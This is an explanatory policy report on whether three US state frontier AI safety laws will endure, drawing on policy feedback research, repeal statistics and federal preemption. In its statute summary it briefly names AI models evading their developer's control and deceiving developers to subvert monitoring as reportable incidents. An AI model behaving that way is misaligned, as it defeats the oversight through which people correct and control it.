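# Will AI safety laws last? Constituencies, bipartisan support and policy feedback

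## Which AI safety laws exist, and what would it mean for them to last?

AI safety laws require the developers of the most capable AI systems to plan for severe accidents and misuse, publish those plans, and report serious incidents to a public authority. Three American states have one, starting with California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. No state had previously put such broad duties on these developers, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature rewrote it in March 2026. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026.

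These are ordinary statutes, so the legislature that passed one can repeal or weaken it by the same procedure, and Congress can override all three at once. The oldest has been in force for less than a year, so any forecast of how long they will last has to draw on what has happened to other laws and on the early fights over these.

The European Union has had its own AI Act since 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the Act covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law. But most research on why laws last, and most fights over AI rules, concern the United States.

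### What the three state laws require

All three statutes regulate frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators used computing power as a stand-in. A general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that the three acts share one template, with nearly identical definitions.

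The laws target "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The laws don't cover biased hiring software or bad medical advice.

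To guard against that risk, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company will treat a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards it will then apply, and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, does not set an acceptable level of risk or forbid a release. The company sets its own limits, and the state can seek a penalty if it breaks them. The company can also change its framework, and even weaken it, without a legislative vote or anyone's approval. It must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

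A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. They also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks they see in using their models internally.

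The incident reporting rules set a high bar. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. One category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours of the developer having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred.

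The California and Illinois acts protect whistleblowers, but New York's has no such section. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company, with monthly updates on any investigation. In California, an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover attorney's fees. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also changes the state's general whistleblower statute, so that no employer may retaliate against any employee for disclosing a violation in good faith.

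Only Illinois requires a third-party audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year who has technical expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the company. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls this a relatively modest check, since the auditor tests a company against its own framework and does not judge whether the safeguards are adequate. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) adds that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Even so, legislators elsewhere dropped the third-party requirement, which, according to CSIS, earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act had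 included.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat |
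| Administering body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

Some published summaries of the New York law do not match its current text. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives it a casualty threshold of 100 people and a $100 million computing-cost test. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) sets the threshold at 50 people and has no cost test. The penalties are small in all three states. A $3 million fine is at most 0.6% of the annual revenue a developer needs to count as "large".

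As of December 2026 Congress has passed no comparable statute, though several bills are pending. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious ones in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Even without such a law, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five leading developers to evaluate their models before release, and the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

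### How a law can end or shrink

A law ends most plainly by repeal, when the legislature passes a new act that removes it. Amendment changes a law's terms but leaves it standing. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart. New York's 2026 act formally repealed the article that legislators had passed the year before but replaced it with another, so the state still has a frontier AI law under the same name. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the negotiation between the governor and the bill's sponsor that preceded the change.

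A legislature could release most developers from the heavier duties by amending one number, raising the revenue threshold from $500 million to $50 billion. Leaving the computing-power threshold unchanged can have a similar effect, because a developer that learns to build a dangerous model with less computing power no longer meets the definition. California's legislators anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but they kept the decision for themselves.

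A sunset clause ends a law on a set date. This shifts the advantage to the law's opponents, who only have to block a renewal instead of assembling a majority for repeal. None of the three state laws has a sunset clause, but a federal discussion draft of June 2026 did. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's transparency and audit duties would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, and so would its freeze on state laws about how developers build models.

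That freeze is an example of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state one. Congress can set a floor, which leaves states free to be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Preemption is the largest single threat to the state laws, because one act of Congress could override all three, which would otherwise take three separate repeals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that an earlier federal plan would have "federalized" all three states' frontier safety laws, according to the office of the plan's Democratic co-author. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would leave stronger state laws in place.

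The state laws also include a voluntary version of this. Once a state has designated an equivalent federal standard, a developer may declare that it will meet that standard, and the state then treats it as compliant. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting. In Illinois, it covers the whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires outside audits. A developer that makes the declaration and then fails to meet the federal standard violates state law, so the state can still punish it.

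A law can also stop working without being repealed. Agencies need money to administer it, and states fund this work differently. New York and Illinois charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the law. California's SB 53 has no such fee, so its administration depends on the state budget. Its plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute has no legal effect until legislators appropriate money for it.

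These laws could go unenforced without any legislature voting to change them. In each state only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and the New York and Illinois acts expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. If the attorney general never brings a case, developers have little to fear beyond bad publicity. Outsiders might be slow to notice, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The public will instead get anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

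Finally, a court can strike down a law or part of it. President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* explains that the order directed officials to refer such laws to the task force if they burden interstate commerce or raise other constitutional concerns. The order does not itself displace any state law. The California and New York acts include severability clauses, which keep the rest of an act in force if a judge voids one provision.

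### Durability and entrenchment

Durability is how long a law stays in force with its main requirements intact, whatever the reason. If Illinois dropped the audit requirement from SB 315, or if the state's attorney general ignored every missed report, the act would still exist, but a good part of it would not have lasted.

Entrenchment is narrower than durability. A law is entrenched when it has become hard to repeal or weaken, even for opponents who hold power. The difficulty may be political, because voters or organised groups would punish the attempt, or practical, because companies and agencies have arranged their work around the rules and would have to pay to rearrange it. A law can be durable without being entrenched if it has survived only because its opponents lacked the votes or nobody cared enough to attack it.

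The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the law is still in force. The difference shows when opponents win office and try to reverse it. The three state laws have had little of that test in their own states, where Democratic governors signed all of them, and the next Congress may not test them either. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. If the state laws are intact in 2028, that may be partly because opponents of state regulation had too few votes in Congress.

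### Three reasons to expect the laws to last

One argument that these laws will last is that their beneficiaries will defend them. Political scientists call the effect of an existing policy on later politics "policy feedback". A policy can create a constituency, a group with a stake in the law and the ability to fight for it. Pensioners, for example, know what they would lose if their pensions stopped. But an AI safety law pays nobody, and its main benefit is preventing a disaster, so it is far from clear who would oppose a repeal. Auditors, safety staff and companies that already comply might, but the argument fails if they are too few or too indifferent.

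Others expect cross-party support to make these laws last, because neither party will want to repeal a law that both voted for. SB 53 had only Democratic sponsors, but it passed the California Assembly by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The argument holds only if laws with broad support survive longer than party-line ones, and if the votes reflected some commitment rather than a lack of attention.

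The third claim is that people support the policy itself, whoever sponsors it. People often take their view of an issue from a party cue, which is information about where a party or leader stands. Trump gave one in September 2026 when he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Voters who favour audits for their own reasons should still favour them after a remark like that. If many do not, cross-party support is much less secure than a lopsided vote suggests, because one leader could remove half of it.

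## How can a law create its own political support?

In a 1935 study of American tariffs, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". For decades afterward, most political scientists still treated laws as the result of political fights and rarely as a cause of later ones. In the 1980s and early 1990s, scholars of the history of pensions and welfare built a theory on his remark. Theda Skocpol (1996), in *The Politics of American Social Policy, Past and Future*, summarized the theory as "policies make, and subsequently remake, politics".

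Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) divides the effects of a policy on later politics into two kinds. Resource effects come from the money, legal powers and access to officials that a policy provides, which give recipients a reason to protect it. Interpretive effects come from what people learn or come to believe because of the policy, such as whom to blame for a problem or what the state owes them. A pension can have both effects, by giving retired workers an income to protect and by convincing them that they earned it. Both kinds can influence government officials, interest groups or the general public.

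Policy feedback can be self-reinforcing, which makes a policy harder to reverse over time, or self-undermining, which weakens the policy's support or strengthens its opponents. These terms are clearer than "positive" and "negative" feedback, the labels scholars used to use. *Beyond Positive and Negative* (Busemeyer, Abrassart and Nezi, 2021) points out that the older labels caused confusion because one school used "positive" for whatever keeps a policy stable and another used it for whatever speeds up change.

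### Civil War pensions, from benefit to lobby

Skocpol's best-known case is the pension system for Union soldiers. In July 1862 Congress made everyone who had served since March 1861 potentially eligible for a pension, along with their widows, orphans and dependent orphan sisters (National Archives, *Prologue Magazine*). At first the system paid only for disabilities from the war, and officials controlled it tightly, according to Sven Wilson's *Prejudice and Policy* (2010).

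In 1879 Congress let disabled veterans claim payments backdated to the day of their discharge, so a new claim could bring a large lump sum. Claims rose sharply, and veterans had a strong reason to organise. Their main association, the Grand Army of the Republic, grew from 45,000 members in 1879 to 86,000 in 1881 and 295,000 in 1885. In 1881 and 1882 it set up a committee in Washington to lobby Congress and the Pension Bureau, the agency that handled claims. It also campaigned for Black veterans, whose applications white officials could reject without fear of retribution, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Civil War Pensions*. Skocpol counts the Grand Army's thousands of local clubs among the key supporters of generous pensions from the mid-1880s, because they kept congressmen across the North interested in the spending.

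Congress then widened the programme in two main steps, according to the Clara Barton Museum's *A Creature of Its Time*. In 1890 it granted pensions for disabilities that began after the war, and in 1907 it granted them to every veteran aged 62 or older. The Grand Army's membership peaked in 1890 at 410,000, about 39% of surviving Union veterans. Pensions took 41.6% of the federal budget in 1893, by Sven Wilson's figures. In 1910 about 28% of all elderly American men received one of these pensions.

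The order of events fits the theory, since most of the Grand Army's growth came after the 1879 act. But feedback was only part of the cause. Skocpol also stresses that elections in the East and Midwest were very close, that Republicans needed veterans' votes there, and that high tariffs gave the government plenty of money to spend. A lobby of the same size might have won much less if seats had been safe and the government had been short of money.

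The pensions also created opposition. Lawyers and local officials helped some people claim money they had no right to. The Social Security Administration's *Civil War Pensions* quotes Skocpol's guess that, among the almost one million people who drew pensions in 1910, thousands and perhaps tens of thousands had no genuine claim. Middle-class reformers came to see the system as a patronage scandal. The pensions survived, but support for extending them to everyone fell. Pierson notes that the memory of the scandal worked against new federal social programmes until the New Deal of the 1930s.

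### Five kinds of feedback

Researchers now sort the mechanisms into five types, and each has a self-reinforcing and a self-undermining form. Social Security, the federal old-age pension that Congress created in 1935, shows the self-reinforcing form of all five.

People and firms plan around a policy, assuming it will stay, and this makes it expensive to abandon. Pierson took this idea from economists who had studied why inferior technologies survive. The QWERTY keyboard remained standard after better layouts appeared because typists had learned it and manufacturers wanted one standard. Social Security pays today's pensioners out of today's contributions, so a switch to private savings would make one generation of workers pay for both their parents' retirement and their own. For that reason, President Ronald Reagan could not privatise it. Britain's earnings-related pension was much less developed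 because Conservative and Labour governments kept alternating in office, so Margaret Thatcher was able to move pensions towards private provision.

Policy feedback can be self-undermining when a policy's benefits shrink or when the policy is easy to abandon. A new urban motorway, for example, may fill with traffic and lose its supporters. A rule is easy to repeal if nobody had to build anything or learn much to comply with it.

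A law that provides benefits gives people something to defend. When politicians proposed cuts to Social Security and Medicare (public health insurance for older people) in the 1980s and 1990s, older Americans sent surges of letters to their representatives and helped defeat the cuts. No other age group responded with such surges. Older Americans also had a strong organisation, AARP, which had attracted members partly by selling insurance for costs that Medicare didn't cover.

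People also organise when a law imposes losses on them. Pierson cites the political scientist David Vogel on the American regulations of the late 1960s and early 1970s, which helped to create a better-organised opposition to regulation. Many of these regulations applied across industries, so executives who had thought of themselves as steelmakers or grocers saw that they had a common interest and founded or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce.

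A law can build support by shaping what people believe about it and what they pay attention to. President Franklin Roosevelt expected workers who had paid into Social Security to feel that they had earned their pensions, and thought that this would make the programme impossible to dismantle. Politicians can also deal with only a few problems at a time, so they tend to leave alone a programme that seems to work, and experts stop designing replacements for it.

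Public attention can build support for a program, but a conspicuous failure can reverse that effect. NASA chose a crewed shuttle over uncrewed craft, and its supporters hoped that the extra attention to each flight would strengthen public backing. The *Challenger* explosion in 1986 also drew that attention, and it badly damaged the agency's reputation.

A programme with its own source of money, such as Social Security with its payroll tax, can stay out of annual budget fights. But dependence on that tax also produced funding crises, which prompted Congress to rewrite parts of the programme in 1977 and 1983. A programme that draws on general revenue can instead lose money to other commitments in a bad year. The New York and Illinois AI laws impose charges on large developers, which makes them closer to the payroll-tax model than California's law is.

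**State capacity.** Officials who run a programme gain skills, contacts and often a belief in its purpose. Social Security's administrators protected it from cutbacks during the Second World War, when few people yet drew a pension and it had no strong constituency. They later lobbied for its expansion and for Medicare. An agency that lacks the money or expertise for its task is likely to make visible mistakes that discredit the law. Some officials also dislike what they administer. US Treasury staff have tended to disdain tax breaks, old and new, which may help to explain why Congress finds old tax breaks easier to remove than old spending programmes.

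### When feedback is strong

A policy gains defenders most readily when its benefits are large, when recipients notice them and can trace them to the government, and when the recipients can organise. Pierson took the ideas of visibility and traceability from the political scientist Douglas Arnold. A manufacturer can see how a tariff affects its profits, but a shopper who pays more because of the tariff is unlikely to connect the price with trade policy, since more steps separate the two. It also matters whether the people affected know one another. Homeowners near a toxic dump will talk about it, while people who lose disability payments usually don't know others in the same position.

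The American welfare reform of 1996 shows how much a law's effect on public opinion depends on people's contact with the programme it changes. Congress imposed time limits and work requirements on cash assistance, which closely matched the public's complaints about it. Afterwards the public was no more willing to spend money on the programme, no warmer towards its recipients, and no more favourable to the Democrats, whose president had signed the reform. Most voters had never received cash welfare and knew nobody who did.

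Much less is known about how often these conditions hold. Pierson wrote in 1993 that researchers had persuasive illustrations but didn't know how common the effects were. Galvin and Thurston (2017), in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, treat self-reinforcement as one of many courses a policy might take, and some policies never take hold. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, call the power of policies to remake politics "contingent, conditional, and contested". The famous cases also make self-reinforcement look more common than it is, because scholars tend to study programmes that grew large.

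Evidence from opinion surveys is mixed too. Busemeyer and colleagues cite a careful test of whether support for the welfare state is strongest in Scandinavia and weakest in the English-speaking countries, as it should be if welfare states create their own supporters. The test found little overall sign of this pattern. They also describe a rival model in which the public behaves like a thermostat, asking for less when government does more and for more when it does less. If that model applied to AI, passing one safety law would reduce demand for the next. Party conflict may have weakened feedback further. Pierson and Jacob Hacker, who edited a special issue of The ANNALS (2019), argue that polarisation and inequality have made it much harder for new programmes to win the broad acceptance that earlier ones had.

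### How policies undo themselves

Most early research looked for ways that policies reinforce themselves. More recent work, including Patashnik's *Limiting Policy Backlash* (2019), examines how a policy can produce the opposition that later weakens it.

A law can also create opposition when organised interests discover losses they had not foreseen. Several American states passed clean energy laws whose effects utilities and fossil fuel companies had underestimated. Once the companies saw what the laws could cost them, they fought to have the laws reversed. Supporters can change their minds as well. Farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups at first united behind the European Union's support for biofuels. As the effects on land use and food prices became clearer, part of that coalition turned against the policy, and the EU reduced its support without ending it.

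Politicians can also exploit people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. A policy that leaves most voters better off may still be vulnerable to an opponent who talks only about what it takes from them. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* argues that scholars have concentrated on benefits, although taxes and restrictions on behaviour should also feed back into politics.

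A third danger is that a policy becomes easier to repeal once a workable replacement exists, which gives groups that dislike the policy a reason to pay for research on alternatives. State AI laws look vulnerable to this. A member of Congress who would hesitate to abolish safety rules can vote to replace three state laws with one federal framework and describe the vote as support for safety, even if the new rules are weaker.

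A law can be gradually weakened without much opposition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks to make the system simpler and more neutral. George H. W. Bush was vice-president when it passed, but after winning the presidency in 1988 he pushed for new corporate tax breaks, as Patashnik and Zelizer recount. Each new break had the support of particular companies, while the gains from the simpler code were small and spread across all taxpayers.

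### The politics of a disaster that does not happen

In *Political Organizations* (1973), the political scientist James Q. Wilson suggested that who fights over a law depends on whether its benefits and its costs each fall on a small group or on almost everyone. He later gave the four combinations the names that most textbooks now use.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
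| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over labour law | Client politics: an organised group gains and hardly anyone objects, as with veterans' pensions |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: organised losers face a scattered public, as with pollution control | Majoritarian politics: the outcome depends on general opinion, as with Social Security |

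The frontier AI laws belong in the lower left because their heavier duties fall on a handful of large developers, while any reduction in catastrophic risk benefits everyone. In Wilson's account, such a law usually passes because a determined advocate uses a scandal or a crisis to rouse the public. The regulated firms remain attentive to the law after the public loses interest.

Pierson doubted that a few policy types could predict political outcomes, because a policy has many features that matter and their effects depend on parties and institutions. The grid also leaves out how large the costs are. The AI laws' maximum fines are small next to the revenue of the companies they cover, and a company that finds a duty cheap to meet has little reason to spend money fighting it. If opponents don't fight hard, even a weak constituency may be enough to keep a law in place.

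Even so, a law that reduces risk may get little credit for the disasters it prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law cuts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. A country's chance of getting through ten years without one then rises from about 82% to about 90%. Out of a hundred such decades, the law prevents a catastrophe in about nine, but nobody can tell those nine from the 82 in which nothing would have happened anyway. In the rest, a catastrophe occurs despite the law, and many voters will conclude that the law failed.

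So the law could be well worth having and still meet none of the conditions for strong feedback. Its total benefit may be very large, but people can't see it arrive or trace it to a statute, and it goes to the whole population, which is the hardest group to organise. The costs, by contrast, fall on developers, who have to write frameworks and file reports from the day the law takes effect and know which legislature is responsible. Pierson observed that politicians prefer early benefits and delayed costs, which a law against rare disasters can't offer.

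Ordinary regulation is sometimes better at building support. Support for smoking bans rose in France, Germany and the Netherlands after the bans came in, and in the United States people became more likely to regard second-hand smoke as harmful. But anyone who walked into a bar could notice a smoking ban, whereas few people will ever read a frontier AI framework. Financial regulation is a closer comparison. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. When Patashnik and Zelizer wrote about it three years later, powerful industries already opposed it, and many of its promised benefits were still not apparent to ordinary Americans.

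People may have wanted AI regulation before any law existed, and may go on wanting it. But the theory gives no reason to expect that the law will add to that support, or that people who approve of it in a survey will write to their representatives when someone proposes to weaken it.

Medicare's first months show what a government can do when a law has beneficiaries who will defend it. President Lyndon Johnson invited the leaders of the American Medical Association to what they thought was a press conference about Vietnam. A reporter asked whether doctors would boycott Medicare, and Johnson pressed the association's senior representative to answer. The representative said the association had every intention of obeying the law. Johnson was confident that pensioners would mobilise for their benefits and that the public would turn on doctors who refused to treat them. A governor facing a reluctant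 AI developer has no comparable group of beneficiaries to call on.

### The officials and intermediaries who remain

If the public is unlikely to mobilise, the people who work with a risk-reducing law will have to defend it. These people are officials and intermediaries between the public and the regulated firms, such as auditors, compliance staff and advocacy groups. There are few of them, but they would notice a technical amendment and understand what it does.

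Legislators can strengthen such groups by how they design a law. Pierson describes how Sweden and some other countries let trade unions administer unemployment funds. This gave workers a strong reason to join a union, and membership rose quickly and settled at a higher level than in countries with a different design. Even modest help can matter a great deal where few organisations exist. In the early 1960s the American federal government supported a network of state commissions on women, which subsidised communication among activists. This weak initiative influenced which women's groups developed because there were hardly any others. Interest groups in AI safety are also young, so a requirement that creates even a few paying jobs, as Illinois's audits may, could have more effect now than it would if many groups were already established.

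Pierson expected experts and civil servants to matter most in technical decisions that involve few people, because "puzzling" over what works then counts for more than political force. Frontier AI fits that description. The public will not see the incident reports themselves, so officials will be the first to know whether the rules catch problems. If they do, the agencies will have evidence that no one else can offer to a legislature considering repeal.

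But officials who depend on an industry may not want to defend the law against it. Regulators often need information and skilled people that only the regulated firms have, and Pierson cites research on how this dependence helps firms turn their preferences into policy, which is known as regulatory capture. AI developers have the models, the internal test results and many of the people who understand them. The three state laws are also assigned to bodies whose main task is something else, which is emergency management in California and Illinois and financial supervision in New York. Social Security's early administrators fought for their programme because it was the reason their agency existed, but an emergency office that handles a few AI reports a year has much less reason to fight for an AI law.

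## How long do laws survive, and does bipartisan passage help?

American laws are most at risk of repeal in roughly their first ten years, and those that survive that period tend to last for decades. Support from both parties appears to make repeal less likely, but it does not clearly prevent amendment. Some of its apparent benefit may come from a law's subject, since easy subjects attract broad support and few opponents.

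### Policies that barely passed and policies that barely failed

Counting surviving laws can't show whether passing them made a difference, because voters might have adopted a popular policy eventually anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, then at Stanford, got around this problem by studying close votes. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reprints the abstract, which describes data on more than 800 state policies put to referendums since 1900. All of them finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%.

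Freitas-Groff used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. A measure that wins 50.4% of the vote is probably about as popular as one that wins 49.6%. Only the first becomes law, though bad weather on polling day could have swapped their results. If the narrow winners and narrow losers are otherwise alike, any later difference in how many are in force must come from the result of the vote.

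Just after the vote, all the winning proposals had passed and none of the losing ones had, a gap of 100 percentage points. A century later, just under 80% of the winning proposals were in force, as were just under 40% of the losing ones, because many had passed at a later attempt. The remaining gap of about 40 points is the lasting effect of winning the original vote. Most of the narrowing happened in the first 20 years, since Stanford IRiSS reports the same 40-point effect after 20, 40 and 100 years.

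The gap shrank by about 60 points, roughly 20 because winning policies disappeared and 40 because losing ones were later adopted, so a narrow defeat was about twice as likely to be reversed as a narrow victory. Local votes on land conservation fit this pattern. A municipality where a conservation measure barely fails later holds about 0.5 more referendums, and passes about 0.28 more, than one where the measure barely passes.

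Freitas-Groff graded the importance of each measure on a five-point scale and used official forecasts of its effect on state finances. Neither predicted how persistent a policy would be, which suggests that the surviving policies are not simply trivial ones that nobody bothers to repeal. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect of passage larger, because legislatures often repeal such policies. Results were similar for left-wing and right-wing measures and across subjects, although the data include few measures on any one subject.

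### Do laws last because people forget them?

Freitas-Groff argues that measures that pass last because people stop paying attention. A measure tends to reach the ballot when voters and politicians are paying unusually close attention to it. Their attention then falls back towards normal, and few people care enough to reopen the question. Defeats last for the same reason, so a state that narrowly rejects a policy may go without it for decades even if most voters come to want it.

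Some of the data support this account. Policies that directly affected many people, or that had drawn a lot of news coverage before the election season, were less persistent, although the difference was not dramatic. Freitas-Groff also looked for signs that people changed their minds in response to a policy, or that policies built their own support over time, and found none.

That directly challenges policy feedback theory. In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris had modelled persistence as feedback theorists would expect. In their model, a policy leads its beneficiaries to do things that make them willing to pay more to keep it, as when a farmer buys machinery that is profitable only with a subsidy. If most policies worked like this, support for them should grow as they get older.

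The two accounts may be compatible. An average over 800 measures can hide strong feedback in a few, and Civil War pensions were an unusual policy. Feedback can also work through small organised groups, whose efforts might not show up in public opinion. Such groups may have most influence when everyone else has lost interest. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Eric Patashnik gave more weight to organised interests than to opinion polls taken when a law passes, because interest groups follow the details of policy and most voters don't.

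The finding is another reason to doubt that the public will grow attached to AI safety laws, but it also suggests that the laws may not need defenders if nobody attacks them.

### From referendums to AI statutes

Legislatures passed the three state AI laws, so the laws aren't protected in the same way as a policy passed by referendum. In California, legislators generally can't repeal a statute passed by voter initiative without voter approval, unless the initiative allows it, but they can repeal SB 53 with an ordinary bill. Freitas-Groff also collected data on state and congressional legislation and found a similar pattern, but with much smaller samples and shorter follow-up.

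One difference was that bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and tax measures showed a similar pattern. The original vote matters less when legislators can strengthen or weaken a policy rather than only accept or reject it. Frontier AI laws are easy to adjust in this way because they contain revenue thresholds, reporting deadlines and maximum fines.

The votes on the AI laws also weren't close. Freitas-Groff estimated in a simulation that the effect of passage a century later is about 25% smaller for measures with more than 55% support. The effect is smaller because more of these measures would have passed eventually even if the first attempt had failed, not because popular laws end sooner.

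Growing attention to AI is a bigger problem for the comparison. Attention to a typical referendum measure fades after the vote, but attention to AI has grown since California passed SB 53, as the frontier AI bills now before Congress suggest. Freitas-Groff's results suggest that policies are less persistent when attention to their issue grows after passage. The measured effect is modest, but it comes mostly from issues that changed more slowly than AI. More attention could also lead legislators to make the laws stricter.

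### Why repeal is harder than passage

Congress seldom repeals a major law. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, searched newspapers and historical reference works and found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, about 1.3 in each two-year Congress. For a later book, they classified every bill introduced over a 60-year period. Repeal bills were less likely to pass either chamber than bills for new laws, amendments, appropriations or reauthorisations, even after they controlled for other features of the bills.

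Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, gives three reasons why laws are hard to repeal. First, sponsors of a new law can adjust its terms and trade favours until they have a majority, but sponsors of a pure repeal can only offer a return to the old policy, which leaves them little to trade. Second, laws gain defenders as they age. Ragusa used this argument to predict that the subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, the climate law of 2022, had a good chance of surviving the Congress elected in 2024, but that Congress cut many of them. Third, a party treats its laws as part of its reputation and will resist a repeal that gives its rival a victory, even when the law works badly.

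These obstacles offer much less protection against federal preemption. A bill that replaces three state laws with a national framework creates new law, so its sponsors can bargain over its contents, offering child safety rules to one group of members of Congress and research money to another. The low rate of repeal therefore makes the state laws look safer than they are.

### Who repeals laws, and when

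Ragusa and Birkhead used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live after a diagnosis or treatment. They used it to estimate the chance that a law still in force would be repealed in each period, and how that chance changed with political conditions. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often ended wartime laws soon after the war.

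Characteristics of the party in power had the largest effects on repeal. Repeal was more likely when the majority party was united, and when it had recently returned from a long time in opposition. A party returning to power has a backlog of laws it wants to undo, and has often campaigned on undoing them. Each condition also strengthened the effect of the other. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, give the example of the Republicans who took both chambers in 1995 after decades mostly in the minority. A one standard deviation rise in their unity would have increased the probability of repeal by 208%, roughly tripling it. For a party that had held both chambers for the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

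These Republicans did repeal several landmark laws, including the national speed limit and the main cash welfare programme. Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that repeals are attempts to fix laws that aren't working. If that holds for AI, good incident data and a clean record would give a safety law only limited protection from a determined new majority.

The risk of repeal also varies with a law's age. Ragusa's first study of repeal, summarised in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010), followed landmark laws enacted between 1951 and 2006. Their risk of repeal rose for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then fell steadily. Patashnik cites similar figures from Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who studied federal programmes. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5% chance of being changed or ended, including a 1% chance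 of being ended. Over the decade, this adds up to a chance of between a third and two-fifths of being changed or ended, including about a one in ten chance of being ended.

Patashnik and Ragusa both see the falling risk as a sign of entrenchment, since a law needs time to build a constituency. But the risk would also fall if some laws were weak from the start and Congress removed those first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all laws face a 10% chance of repeal every year and the other half a 1% chance. The average risk for surviving laws would fall from 5.5% at the start to about 3.5% after ten years and about 2.2% after 20, even though each law's own risk stayed the same, because many of the weak laws would be gone.

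A frontier AI law that lasts ten years will probably survive longer, but its age won't prove that anyone has come to defend it. A quiet first year or two is weak evidence that the law is safe, because the risk rises early on and opponents may need several elections to win the power to act.

### Veto points

Laws may also last because the American system makes them hard to change. A federal bill normally has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Each of these stages is a veto point, where someone can block the bill. A law's supporters can therefore stop a repeal by winning at any one of them. This can keep a law in force even if the public dislikes it and no interest group has organised around it.

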